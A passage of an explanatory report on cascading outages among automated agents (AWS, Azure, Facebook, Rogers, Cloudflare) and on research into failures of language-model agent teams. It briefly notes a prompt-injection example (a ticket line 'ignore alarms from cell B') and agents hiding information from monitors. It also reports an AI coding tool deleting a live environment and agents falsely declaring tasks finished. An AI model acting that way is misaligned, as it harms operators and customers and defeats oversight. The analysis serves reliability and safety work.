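A clean-up also started an outage that month in Microsoft's Azure Front Door, which receives web traffic at more than 200 sites and passes it to customers' applications. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, explain that a software defect had produced faulty configuration data on 7 October, and an automatic protection system had stopped it from spreading. On 9 October engineers removed the stuck data by hand, bypassing this protection. The faulty data reached more sites and triggered a hidden bug that crashed servers. Traffic then moved automatically to the remaining sites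 and overloaded them, according to Microsoft's preliminary review, which the software company Boltrics reproduced in *Intermittent issues in Business Central and scanning*. Failure rates peaked at about 17% in Africa and 6% in Europe. On 29 October, different faulty data passed every health check because it crashed servers only later, when they were freeing memory. By then the system had distributed the data worldwide and saved it as its "last known good" configuration. Microsoft now requires clean-ups to go through the same stages and health checks as other changes, and requires servers to finish processing a configuration before a rollout continues.

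### From fixed rules to AI agents

Some commentators treat these outages as a preview of what AI agents will do. Constellation Research's *AWS delivers outage post mortem* asked what would happen when autonomous AI agents amplify a problem. Joe Vaccaro, a vice president at Cisco, went further in SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026), arguing that the AWS and Azure outages already show the pattern, in which every system works correctly but the combination fails. In his hypothetical example, a performance agent enlarges a slow database, a cost agent shrinks it and a routing agent sends it more traffic, and two minutes later the database is down. Vaccaro recommends wider monitoring, which Cisco sells.

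Vaccaro's account of the outages understates the faults in the systems involved. AWS calls the DNS fault a defect, and the formal model showed that the code had departed from a correct design. At Microsoft, engineers had bypassed the protection system, so the clean-up did not work "as designed", contrary to his account. One of AWS's alarms had identified the cause, although he says that each failure was invisible from inside any single system. The Enactors also fit his example poorly, because they were three copies of one program with the same goal.

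The later failures in the AWS outage support him better, because the load balancers' health checks, zone failover and Lambda's automation were different agents whose reactions spread a fault that had begun elsewhere. Faults can spread this way however the agents make decisions. A false health check result would also mislead a language-model agent, unless it had other evidence. An AI agent could also repeat the Enactor's mistake if it checked a setting, spent a minute reasoning and then made its change without checking again.

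Fixed-rule automation still produces these errors. Microsoft's *Azure status history* describes an outage on 29 September 2026 in Sweden that affected its hosted AI models, though the agents at fault followed fixed rules. Traffic to a supporting service rose to about 20 times its normal level, and the service ran out of network connections. Its health check needed a connection to a database, so the check failed even though the database was healthy. Automation then restarted one instance after another, which left fewer to handle the requests. The loop ended after more than five and a half hours, when engineers changed the check to no longer need a remote connection. The next day, another set of checks marked network gateways as healthy before they had their routing settings. Updates then moved on to the backup gateways, and some customers lost both.

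The outages cannot show how often AI agents would cause such chains, and they offer little evidence of how easily engineers could repair them. AWS had a fix for the race condition within two days because its engineers could compare written rules with a model of every possible sequence. A language model has no such rules. However, an agent that could connect the failed health checks with the backlog in Network Manager might have stopped the failover well before 9:36 AM, or it might equally have terminated more instances.

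Amazon has had one disputed incident with a language-model agent. The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages* relays a Financial Times report that engineers let the company's AI coding tool, Kiro, make changes to a customer system in December 2025. The tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. Amazon blames misconfigured access controls, says the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their spending, and denies the newspaper's claim of a second outage. Amazon now requires peer review for access to live systems. Neither account mentions another agent reacting to the change, so the incident is evidence of the danger of giving one agent too much access rather than of cascading failures.

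## How operators lose sight of what agents are doing

Engineers can have working alarms and still not understand an outage. Amazon's engineers had such alarms in October 2025 but took almost three hours to stop a harmful failover. Other operators have had far less information. Their monitoring may depend on the failing network, or each agent's log may show only successful actions because the fault lies in how those actions combined. Several agents, teams and vendors may each hold part of the record. Agents may also act faster than people can review their work, and the conditions behind a decision may change before anyone investigates.

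### Monitoring that fails with the network

In 2021 AWS ran its monitoring, its internal DNS and part of the software that manages virtual servers on an internal network. Devices connected this network to the main one, which carries customers' applications. At 7:30 AM Pacific time on 7 December, automation that was adding capacity to a service on the main network set off a surge of connections from programs on the internal network. The surge overloaded the connecting devices. The programs should have retried less often, but a hidden fault prevented them from doing so, and the congestion persisted.

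The congestion immediately cut off the operations staff's real-time monitoring (AWS, 2021). Working from logs, they found many internal DNS errors and moved DNS traffic away from the congested devices. By 9:28 AM the DNS errors had stopped and several services had improved, but the congestion remained. Staff still had no monitoring data, and the tools they used to install fixes also ran on the internal network. They worked cautiously because most customers' applications were still running normally. The devices recovered at 2:22 PM, almost seven hours after the surge began. AWS says the loss of monitoring slowed the repair but does not estimate by how much.

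Facebook lost contact with its own network for about six hours on 4 October 2021, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022). According to Engadget, the company said a maintenance command meant to assess the backbone linking its data centres had disconnected it instead. An audit tool should have blocked the command but had a bug.

Fixed-rule automation then made the fault worse. Facebook's DNS servers sit in smaller facilities and announce their addresses to the rest of the internet through the border gateway protocol (BGP), which networks use to exchange routing information. The servers withdraw these announcements if they cannot reach the data centres, because this normally means their own connection is unhealthy (Facebook, 2021). If only one facility is cut off, the rule sends users to another. With the backbone down, every facility applied the rule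 at once, and nobody could look up Facebook's addresses although the DNS servers still worked.

Facebook's engineers could not reach the data centres through either the normal network or the separate emergency network. Many internal tools also failed because they relied on DNS, so the company had to send people to the sites. Communications of the ACM cites news reports that engineers could not get into the buildings. In comments quoted by My TechDecisions, infrastructure chief Santosh Janardhan said that protections against intruders had slowed the recovery, but he considered better everyday security worth the delay. The company had never rehearsed the loss of its whole backbone. It has not said how much sooner service would have returned if remote access had worked.

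The delay is easier to measure at Rogers, a Canadian operator. On 8 July 2022, its staff deleted a filter from some routers during an upgrade. Following their normal rules, those routers flooded the core routers with routing information, and the core routers crashed within minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service, and full restoration took about 26 hours.

Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), written for the Canadian regulator, found that Rogers managed its equipment over a network that depended on the failed core. The operations centre had no backup connection through another company. Staff also used Rogers phones, and the company did not send other operators' SIM cards to remote sites until almost five hours into the outage. Engineers initially could not access the failed routers' error logs and took about 14 hours to find the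 cause.

Missing logs account for only part of those 14 hours. Rogers had made several changes in the same maintenance period, and its incident team suspected two of them. Technicians also focused on the crashed core routers before they examined the routers that were flooding them. Even with immediate access to the logs, they might have needed time to work out which change to reverse.

The loss of communication also delayed warnings to the companies that route emergency calls. Rogers took almost four hours to alert them, and said its operations centre had been unable to contact them earlier. Meanwhile, its radio masts kept transmitting, so many customers' phones stayed connected to them and did not switch to another operator for emergency calls.

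Rogers has since built a separate management network and added backup connections from other companies. Facebook already had a separate way to reach its equipment, but lost it along with the main one. A backup is useful only if it avoids the main network's hidden dependencies as well as its cables. For example, engineers with a working backup connection still can't log in if the login system is reachable only through the failed network.

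### Misdiagnosis at Cloudflare

Engineers can also have plenty of data and draw the wrong conclusion. When Cloudflare, which delivers and protects traffic for many websites, had a major outage on 18 November 2025, its engineers at first mistook it for an attack.

The company uses a learned model to distinguish people from bots. Fixed-rule software rebuilt a configuration file for this model every five minutes and sent it to the whole network. A change to database permissions made the query behind the file return duplicate rows, but only when it ran on a part of the database that already had the change. The duplicates pushed the file from its usual 60 or so features past the limit of 200, which crashed the software that routes customers' traffic.

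The network kept recovering and failing again because some runs produced a good file and others a bad one. Cloudflare (2025) calls this "very unusual behavior for an internal error". By coincidence, its status page also went down, although it is hosted elsewhere and shares no systems with the rest of the company. An attack seemed a better explanation than two unrelated faults at once. A series of very large attacks had also hit the internet shortly before, and staff discussed in the incident chat whether this was another.

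| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | customers' traffic begins to fail |
| 11:31 | an automated test detects the problem |
| 11:32 to 13:05 | engineers investigate a storage service and try limiting traffic and accounts |
| 13:37 | engineers are confident that the configuration file is the trigger |
| 14:30 | a good file restores most traffic |
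| 17:06 | all services are working |

Cloudflare detected the failure in three minutes but took more than two hours to find the trigger. Once engineers knew which file was at fault, they restored most traffic in 53 minutes. The storage service they had investigated first had problems because it depended on the crashed routing software. Cloudflare does not say how much of the two hours engineers spent investigating the suspected attack.

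Rogers also suspected cyberattacks in 2022, and its technology chief warned two competitors about them just over an hour after the filter was deleted. The first symptom of the Facebook outage was misleading too. Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* describes failing DNS as the first sign to outsiders, although the trouble had begun in the backbone.

### Logs without errors

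When part of Cloudflare's network crashed, the part running an older version of the routing software kept working but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used the score to block bots therefore blocked many legitimate visitors, although the software reported no errors.

With several agents, each log can be free of errors even when the combined result is harmful. In the earlier example of late corrections, two agents each correct 60% of the same gap, using readings that are one step old. The table sets their log entries for steps 1 to 3 beside the actual gap:

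| Step | Reading in both logs | Correction in each log | Actual gap before | Actual gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −6 | 10 | −2 |
| 2 | 10 | −6 | −2 | −14 |
| 3 | −2 | +1.2 | −14 | −11.6 |

Both agents follow their rule at every step. An engineer who reads either log alone sees a large reading and a suitable correction. The fault shows only when someone adds the two corrections and compares the total with the actual gap.

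Reid and colleagues, of Australia's Gradient Institute, call this diffuse causation. The harm comes from many reasonable actions, so investigators can attribute it only to the whole group of agents. Their analysis concerns language-model agents, but the example shows that agents following simple rules can also cause harm this way.

They identify two other reasons why attribution fails. The record may be incomplete, as it was while Rogers could not access its router logs. Or the record may be complete, but the decisive step may be hard to pick out. Rogers had this problem too, because it knew which changes it had made but not which had caused the crash. Better records can help in both cases.

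Better records can show how the harm arose even when its causes are diffuse. In the example, the operator could remove either agent or make both correct less, without deciding which was to blame. Reid and colleagues recommend assigning responsibility to particular roles or system owners in advance, so that accountability doesn't depend on finding one decisive action.

Vaccaro's SiliconANGLE article makes the same claim about Cloudflare as about AWS and Azure, saying that the routing software correctly rejected an oversized file. However, Cloudflare's report shows that the software crashed because its code did not handle the error. The failure was visible inside that component, but engineers still had to connect it to a database change made 23 minutes before the first errors. The two agents in the table are a better example of his point, because neither agent's log would contain an error.

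### Records in several places

An investigator often has to assemble the sequence of events from separate logs, and even when each log is clear, must still work out how they fit together. Reid and colleagues call this problem oversight illegibility. They trace it to distributed state, in which the information behind a decision is spread over several agents and the messages between them.

Language-model agents may produce text that appears to explain their reasoning but does not always match the strategy they follow. Reid and colleagues still consider this text one of the best sources for understanding a decision. They also warn that penalising agents for what monitors find may encourage the agents to hide information in their messages.

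Operators sometimes cannot tell from the log which agent acted. If three agents use the same service account, an entry shows only that the account lowered a cell's power. One agent may also act for several teams without recording whose request it was carrying out. Existing identity systems can solve both problems if each agent has its own identity and a named owner.

Knowledge of a network can also be divided among different people. Rogers used core routers from one manufacturer and distribution routers from another. The two makes had different commands, configuration structures and default behaviour, so an engineer had to know both to trace the fault from one to the other. Xona Partners found that the vendors' experts were not actively involved early in the outage, when they could have helped most. It also found shortcomings in how Rogers' departments worked together, although the lack of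 working phones may explain some of them.

The gaps are wider when agents belong to different companies. Each company keeps its own logs, agent identities and monitoring, which aren't connected to those of other companies unless they arranged it beforehand. A mobile operator might have a complete record of its own agents' actions but nothing from the cloud provider whose failover started the cascade.

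Records of past failures are also scattered. Reid and colleagues note that public databases of AI incidents mostly contain harms that are already public. Companies have little reason to publish the smaller failures they catch internally, so an operator may be unable to learn that another operator has seen the same interaction.

### Evidence that disappears

Some evidence exists only briefly. During Cloudflare's alternating failures, an engineer who opened the latest configuration file after a good run would have found nothing wrong. Every run produced a faulty file only after the permissions change had reached the whole database.

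Monitoring can also miss data during an outage, when operators need it most. During the December 2021 outage, AWS's monitoring service for customers was delayed and failed to capture a small amount of data. Those measurements may be permanently missing from customers' records and unavailable to later investigations.

Averages remove detail even when monitoring works. An xApp that acts every half second makes 120 decisions a minute. If the operator stores only the average load for each minute, it cannot later determine what load the xApp read before a particular decision. The average might be 60% even though the load briefly exceeded the limit that triggered the action.

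Repairs can destroy evidence too. Restarting a server clears its memory, and replacing a virtual server may delete logs stored only on it. Engineers may have good reason to restore service first, but they then have less evidence when they look for the cause.

Vaccaro describes a hypothetical two-minute outage that takes engineers three days to reconstruct. Real outages can also be hard to reconstruct, because the readings that prompted each action may no longer exist by the time anyone investigates. Even during an outage, other agents cannot reliably tell whether a change they observe was deliberate or a mistake they should reverse.

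### More actions than people can review

Suppose 20 agents each propose one change every ten minutes, and a reviewer needs two minutes to check each change. The agents produce 120 proposals an hour, but the reviewer can check only 30. After an eight-hour shift, 720 proposals are still waiting. Four reviewers could keep up only if they took no breaks and no proposal needed extra time.

Agents often act in bursts, which makes it even harder for people to keep up. A person spending one minute on each of the 30,000 antenna adjustments T-Mobile made during the January 2026 storm would have needed 500 hours to review them all. In practice, people can supervise such work only by setting limits beforehand, checking samples, or reading a summary of the results.

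Too much work also makes each review less reliable. Reid and colleagues call this oversight saturation, and draw on research about how people supervise automation. Reviewers come to trust the software and stop forming their own view. Repeated approval requests tire them, and they start approving out of habit. Over time, they may lose the skills to recognise a bad decision. An operator may not notice these problems until a serious error gets through, because the approvals continue as before.

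Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. If the queue exceeds it, the operator should add reviewers, slow the agents down or pause less important ones. The operator can also insert known errors into the queue and measure how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 95 of 100 when they have plenty of time but only 60 at normal workload, the difference shows how much the workload weakens the review. Reviewers also need the authority to stop an agent or reverse its changes so that they can act on the errors they find.

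Another option is to send only risky changes to people, while software approves minor ones that are easy to reverse. If one change in ten is risky, the reviewer in the example has 12 to check each hour, which takes 24 minutes. But this depends on classifying the changes correctly.

Rogers used an algorithm to rate the risk of each change in its seven-phase upgrade. It rated the first change "High" and later ones "Medium". By the sixth phase, which included deleting a routing filter, it had lowered the rating to "Low" because the earlier phases had succeeded. Staff therefore did not have to seek higher approval, examine the change more closely or test it in a laboratory. The earlier successes were weak evidence about the sixth phase, because changing a routing filter carried its own risk. Xona Partners considers the low rating contrary to industry practice for such a change.

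### Whether more dashboards help

A dashboard can make scattered records easier to compare by showing measurements from many components on one screen, but it needs a working source of data. During the AWS outage in December 2021, another dashboard would have given operators little help if it had used the same internal network. During Facebook's outage, a new internal tool that relied on DNS would have failed with the others.

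Monitoring can make a failure worse. When Cloudflare's software crashed, its debugging systems automatically added information to each error. There were so many errors that this used a lot of processor time and slowed responses to users. Cloudflare later promised to stop error reports from overwhelming its systems.

More indicators also produce more false alarms. Suppose software checks 200 indicators once a minute, and each check has a one in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm. Staff receive 288 false alarms a day, or one every five minutes. With 400 indicators, they receive 576. Amazon's engineers already had hundreds of alarms to search through in October 2025, so more alarms might not have helped them.

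Xing and Lin (2025) argue in *Looking Forward*, a book chapter on the reliability of AI agents, that monitoring each layer of a system separately hides anomalies that span several layers. Because no single agent can see the whole system, they propose shared monitoring that can detect these anomalies and interrupt the agents. They offer no measurements of how well it would work.

Applying this approach to every possible pair of indicators would produce more alarms than staff could handle. The 200 indicators form 19,900 pairs, which at the same error rate would produce about 20 false alarms a minute. Monitoring only 50 pairs with a known connection would produce a manageable 72 a day, but it would miss any connection engineers have not discovered. Monitoring patterns is therefore most useful for couplings that operators already know about.

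Reid and colleagues propose a map of how information flows between agents, along with tools to search and summarise their logs. These would help when records are complete but scattered, but they could not restore a missing reading, and a summary might omit the small detail that explains the failure. Reid and colleagues also recommend asking reviewers to reconstruct completed tasks and measuring their speed and accuracy. Operators could use the same exercise to test whether a new dashboard improves understanding or only displays more data.

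To reduce alarm overload, Xona Partners advises operators to install software that ranks alarms and suppresses unnecessary ones during every type of change. Rogers has introduced a system that ranks alarms during outages. The published assessment redacts its findings on alarms from the upgrade, so it does not show whether overload delayed the diagnosis in 2022.

Suppressing alarms can also hide a real failure. The upgrade at Rogers caused the outage, so software that muted router alarms during upgrades could have hidden the first signs of the outage. Engineers could mute only the alarms that a change had already produced in a laboratory test, but Rogers' staff did not have to run such a test because of the low risk rating.

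## What changes when the agents are language models

Language-model agents read the same ambiguous indicators as fixed-rule agents and affect each other through the same couplings, but they also pass text to one another, so an error can spread by a second route. When a fixed-rule agent misreads an indicator, the wrong assumption is part of its rule, and an engineer can find it in advance. A language-model agent generates its assumption while running and states it in fluent prose, which the next agent may take as fact.

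### Invented causes and free-text handoffs

Suppose, as in the four-round example, that an energy-saving agent has lowered cell B's power and cell A's load has risen from 70% to 80%. The first of three language-model agents responding to the rise reports that A's load has reached 80% because an evening event has increased demand nearby, although it has no data about any event. The second plans extra capacity for a crowd. The third carries out the plan by moving phones sooner to cell B, where the signal is now weak. The planning agent received an accurate number and an invented cause in the same sentence, and had no way to tell which was which.

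Free text can also contain instructions. A language-model agent might follow a line in a ticket such as "ignore alarms from cell B", which would have no effect on a rule that takes only numeric input. Bilal and colleagues list attacks through prompts and tampered operational evidence among the threats to such agents.

*MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) examined 1,828 recorded runs in which teams of language-model agents answered questions, browsed the web or wrote code. It found 3,044 local errors, meaning errors that did not decide the outcome by themselves. About 15% were hallucinations, which are claims that nothing in the run supported. Failed tool calls (24.5%) and unsuitable actions (23%) were more common. More than half of the successful runs contained at least one local error, so a good outcome is weak evidence that every step was sound. A language model labelled the errors,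 and two people checked 45 runs. They both accepted 64 of the 73 labels they had both reviewed, but between them they noted 21 errors the model had missed.

According to *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, most failures are silent errors of meaning. The run finishes normally, and the mistake is found only when someone reads the output.

### How many failures are coordination failures

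The best-known count comes from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. Six experts read more than 150 records of agent teams at work and sorted what went wrong into 14 types. On 15 records that three of them labelled separately, they agreed closely. The version of April 2025, which covers more than 200 tasks and seven systems, divides the failures into three groups:

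| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specification issues | 41.8% | an agent ignores its task or role, repeats steps or does not know when to stop |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 36.9% | an agent withholds information, ignores another's input or fails to ask for clarification |
| Task verification | 21.3% | the team stops too early, or checks its result badly or not at all |

By this count, a little over a third of the failures were coordination failures. The split is approximate, because another figure in the same version gives each group between 31% and 37%. The misalignment group also includes cases in which an agent's action contradicts its reasoning, which can happen with only one agent.

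These are shares of the failures found, so they don't measure how likely a team is to fail. Six of the systems failed on 41% to 87% of their tasks, but each did different tasks. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) has a similar limit because it draws its categories only from conversations that ended in a wrong answer.

The early runs used GPT-4o and Claude 3. The later version, with over 1,600 records, also includes Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama. All of these models are now old. Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone will not remove the failures, because organisations of capable people also fail when their structure is poor. The tasks were programming, mathematics and general assistance, and none involved running a network.

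### Errors that pass down a chain

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) followed errors through a chain of three agents. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor answered the question after seeing the proposal, and a critic reviewed the result. Barrak tested eight arrangements of three models on 673 programming, logic and school-exam questions. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Claude Sonnet model, which the paper calls version 3.5 in one place and version 4 in another.

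The planner's errors were frequent and depended on the model. On the exam questions, GPT-4o's first answer was wrong 40% of the time and Gemini's 7%. The published repair rates for executors look very low, at 1.3% to 10%, but they match shares of all exam questions, including those the planner had answered correctly. A rough conversion is possible if each model's planning errors were spread evenly over its arrangements:

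| Executor | Wrong answers received (estimate) | Corrected | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 161 | 79 | 49% |
| Gemini | 74 | 10 | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 142 | 12 | 8% |

Claude corrected about half of the errors it received, while the other two models passed on most of theirs. The comparison isn't quite fair to GPT-4o, because three quarters of the wrong answers it received were its own, whereas about two thirds of the wrong answers Claude received came from GPT-4o. Executors rarely changed a correct answer to a wrong one, at most on 1.3% of questions.

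Barrak's main claim is that structured handoffs, in which each agent passes on its answer in a fixed and checked format, prevent errors from spreading. They raised accuracy on the programming questions from 61% to 98% when Claude filled all three roles. However, Claude as planner already answered 96% of those questions correctly in the structured version, before any handoff. It answered only 54% correctly when asked the same questions alone. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the first stage, perhaps from clearer instructions or a better answer format. Structure changed accuracy on the logic questions by −0.1 to +3.8 points.

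The extra stages also barely improved the strongest model's results. A chain of three Gemini agents answered 85.2% of the logic questions correctly and a single agent answered 84.5%, a difference of two questions. The structured chains cost two to three times as much as a single model and took 20 to 25 seconds in heavier settings, which is acceptable for an rApp but too slow for an xApp.

Other agents corrected even fewer errors in the open-ended tasks that Huang and colleagues studied:

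| What happened to the local error | Share |
|---|---|
| the same agent corrected it or found a way around it | 34.6% |
| a managing agent redirected the work | 9.8% |
| another agent repaired it | 1.4% |
| it stayed in place and entered later work | 17.6% |
| it had no interesting consequence, or the run ended | 36.6% |

The table does not show how often another agent had a chance to make a repair. To test whether the errors mattered, the researchers restarted failed runs from the point of an error, once unchanged and once with that step corrected. In four of seven set-ups, the correction raised the share of these runs that succeeded by 23 to 46 percentage points. In the other three, it made no clear difference.

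In all of these tests, the chain ended with an answer. In a network, the last agent changes a parameter, and the first agent receives the result as a new measurement. If the planned move to cell B makes handovers fail, the diagnosis agent may attribute those failures to the imaginary event too.

Huang and colleagues ran some of their restarts with a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B. But none of these studies repeated Cemri's count or Barrak's chain with the strongest models of 2026.

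### Agreement without independent evidence

An operator might ask two other agents to review each diagnosis. Suppose 10% of diagnoses are wrong and each reviewer misses 20% of the errors. If the reviewers err independently, 0.4% of all diagnoses are wrong and still pass both reviews. If they miss exactly the same errors, the figure is 2%. If both tend to miss the same errors that the diagnosing agent makes, nearly all of the original 10% could pass.

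Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one public leaderboard, 71 on another and 20 on a CV-rating task. On the leaderboards, the researchers measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Two models guessing at random on four-option questions would do so a third of the time. Two closely related Llama models did so 97% of the time. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 did so 99.9% of the time, although the researchers knew of no published connection between them.

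Buying agents from different suppliers doesn't guarantee independent answers. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so although better models make fewer mistakes, agreement between two of them may be weaker evidence that a particular answer is right.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions with ten options each. All 37 got 160 of the questions wrong. If they had guessed at random on these, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular wrong answer. On one question, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others, 36 did. Some of these questions may have a faulty answer key. Both studies used general test questions and models from 2025 or earlier, so the rates of shared error on network faults could be quite different.

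Discussion among agents can remove whatever independence their judgments have. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three cases in which agents estimated probabilities together. In one, agents criticised each other's answers, and a correct minority view disappeared. In another, a chain of agents reached a confident figure although the later agents had not checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance. In the third, the agents settled near a midpoint. These are individual cases, so they don't show how often such outcomes occur.

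Three copies of one model could all read cell A's load of 80%, infer new demand, and approve the change. The combined load on A and B would be better evidence of demand, and it has not changed.

### Different results from the same starting point

A fixed rule takes the same action whenever it receives the same input. A language-model agent may not, partly because most models choose their words with some randomness. The unchanged restarts by Huang and colleagues give an idea of the effect. The researchers restored a run to a saved state, kept the next step as it was and let the agents continue. Five of the seven set-ups show the range:

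| Agent system and task | Successful runs that succeeded again | Failed runs that now succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| MathChat, general knowledge | 100% | 1% |
| MathChat, school mathematics | 89.3% | 42.1% |
| MathChat, olympiad problems | 82.0% | 28.0% |
| MrlX, research questions | 40.2% | 9.5% |
| Magentic-One, general assistance | 36.7% | 2.7% |

Nearly two thirds of Magentic-One's restarts from successful runs failed, although nobody had introduced an error. Some of these failures may have occurred because tools and websites responded differently than in the original runs.

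One successful trial of a language-model agent is weak evidence that the next will succeed. Reid and colleagues distinguish capability, which is success under given conditions, from reliability, which is consistent success over repeated trials. They add that small changes in the wording of a prompt can affect the result. The agents may act differently when engineers replay an incident, so engineers need a record of how each agent interpreted its data at the time.

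### A safety study in Open RAN

Few experiments place teams of language-model agents in a telecom setting. In *Safety and Risk Pathways in Cooperative Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Nezami, Bano and colleagues (2025) built a team of five agents for Open RAN. A planner proposed solutions, a coordinator chose one, an allocator turned it into a plan for sharing resources, a coder wrote the program, and an analyser checked it. All five ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already an old model at the time.

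The team worked on five questions about resource allocation and network optimisation, which the same model had generated. Each agent had either a default role description or an alternative, such as "FairnessOriented" for the allocator or "Minimalist" for the coder. This gave 32 combinations, and the team worked through every question five times with each combination.

The analyser's score, where lower means more severe problems, averaged about 10 in the first round and 46 to 48 in later rounds. The agents remembered their earlier attempts, so the rise shows that they improved with revision but does not show how they would do on a new problem. The paper also gives a first-round median of 1 and a lowest score of 5, which cannot both be right.

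Role descriptions made a large difference. In the last round, the best combinations averaged 60 to 63 and the worst 28 to 32. Many of the worst included an analyser described as a "StrictAssessor". Since the analyser helps produce the score, stricter marking could explain part of the gap.

The result most relevant to handoffs is how closely the coder's program matched the allocator's plan. In one combination, the match scored 85.6 with the "Minimalist" coder and 73.8 with the default one, with every other role the same. Changing one agent's description therefore changed how faithfully it carried out another agent's plan.

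Nezami and colleagues added safeguards at three stages:

- **Before execution**, software compares the coordinator's choice with the planner's proposals and searches the code for forbidden functions and conflicting actions.
- **During execution**, the code runs in an isolated environment.
- **Afterwards**, the system measures how far the agents' outputs have drifted between rounds.

A failed check sends the work back to the agent concerned. The results include no comparison without the safeguards, so they don't show how many errors the checks would stop. They also don't include dropped calls or any other effect on a radio network. The paper describes one agent reserving spectrum based on local measurements while another follows a conflicting plan, but this is an illustration that did not occur in the tests.

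### Configuring emulated routers

*NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language-model agent can change a network correctly. The agent received instructions in plain English and worked on emulated routers that ran real vendors' software. In each of up to 20 turns, it could read a configuration, change it, run a diagnostic command, wait, or declare the task finished. Hidden tests then checked how the network behaved. The researchers made 480 tasks from 96 templates. They ran each task with four models, with and without a "thinking" mode in which the model reasons at length before acting, for a total of 3,840 runs.

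| Model | Tasks passed without thinking | Tasks passed with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.6% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.3% | 42.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.6% | 79.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85.2% | 73.8% |

The best agent met 96% of individual requirements on average but left at least one unmet in about one in seven tasks. On a live network, the unmet requirement could be the one that keeps customers connected. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse with thinking enabled, mainly because it sometimes issued several commands in one turn, received an error message and declared the task finished without changing anything.

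Liu and colleagues identify four kinds of failure. Some agents didn't know a protocol or command, some kept checking the network without making progress, and some gave up after an unexpected response. Others replaced details they had been given. One agent used its own addressing scheme instead of the specified addresses and produced a configuration that made sense but solved a different task. Another agent that relied on the original addresses would then have incorrect information about the network.

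A false report of success could also mislead the next agent. When Qwen3-32B with thinking made changes and then declared a task finished, it was wrong slightly more than half the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro without thinking was wrong in about 4% of such cases.

Small changes in the input also affected scores here. Versions of the same template differed only in details such as addresses and router names, yet these differences accounted for a median of 57% of the variation in scores. The researchers set the models' randomness to zero but caution that they could not fully separate the effect of the details from the models' own variation.

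The benchmark tests one agent at a time, so it gives no direct evidence about cascades. Its tests check for unwanted side effects only where the instructions explicitly forbid them. An agent could pass while sending routes to the wrong neighbours or breaking connections elsewhere, and other agents might react to those side effects. The tests also don't cover delay or congestion.

### What language models can read

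The strongest argument for language-model agents is that they can use information that fixed rules leave out. Bilal and colleagues point out that much of the context an operator needs is in work orders, manuals, notes on code changes and handover messages. In Patil's example of the agent that restarted slow servers, a ticket might have included a note that the database was rebuilding an index. A rule that monitors only delay would restart the servers anyway, while a language-model agent could read the ticket and wait.

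Language-model agents could also use information about other agents' plans. A fixed-rule agent can read a message only if its developers agreed on the format beforehand. A language-model agent could read a note from the energy-saving agent saying that it was about to lower cell B's power, look up which cells border B, and conclude that the change would increase cell A's load.

In one run published by Liu and colleagues, an agent showed part of this ability. It had to meet three routing goals on four routers. Its rule for the third goal silently replaced its rule for the first, because both applied to the same interface. The agent checked the routes, noticed that the first rule had stopped working, and found the conflict in the configuration. It then restored the first rule, moved the other to a different router and passed every test.

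If two agents had written those rules, this would have been a direct conflict. A fixed-rule agent that checked only whether the router had accepted its command would have missed it. However, the language-model agent had access to both goals because it was pursuing both. The run was also selected as an example of success, although the wider results suggest that the better agents check routinely. Agents built on the DeepSeek models used more than half of their actions for checking, excluding those that only read the configuration or ended the task.

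The survey by Bilal and colleagues finds comparatively strong evidence for using language models for reading and diagnosis. It also notes that older methods based on causal reasoning and dependency maps can locate faults with fewer resources and in a form that engineers can inspect. None of the studies described here tests whether language-model agents that read each other's stated intentions cause fewer conflicts in a network than agents that do not. The benefit is plausible, but it depends on agents stating their intentions accurately, and a language-model agent can misstate what it is doing.

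### Incidents in live networks

Fixed-rule automation spread all the outages described earlier, so none was a cascade among language-model agents. Published accounts of the disputed Kiro incident at Amazon describe only one language-model agent. Telstra reported only a successful repair from its self-healing trial.

These cases include no public example of a chain reaction among language-model agents in a live network, but that is poor evidence that such chains are unlikely. Nezami and colleagues described real deployments of teams of these agents as scarce in late 2025, so there had been few opportunities for a chain reaction to occur. Companies may also have kept some chain reactions private, and an incident report could describe one that ran partly through free-text messages as only a wrong configuration change.

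## Records and traces that let a chain be reconstructed

An investigator can recognise a chain reaction only if the records connect one agent's action to the reading that made the next agent act. Ordinary telemetry rarely records this connection, even when all the monitoring works.

### Metrics, logs and traces

Engineers sort most telemetry into three types:

| Type | Example | What it can show | What it leaves out |
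|---|---|---|---|
| Metric: a number measured repeatedly | cell A's load each minute | when an indicator moved, and how far | what moved it |
| Log: entries about single events | the load balancer changed the handover offset | what one component did | how the event relates to events elsewhere |
| Trace: the linked steps of one request | a command on its way from an agent to a base station | which component called which, and how long each took | everything outside the request |

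Different types of record are more useful together. Elastic, which sells monitoring software, recommends shared identifiers and synchronised timestamps so that an engineer can go from a log entry to the trace it belongs to. Without them, the order of events may be unclear. In an example on the trade site DZone, an engineer spends eight minutes working out whether two systems' timestamps differ because of a time zone or because one event came first.

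### Following one request

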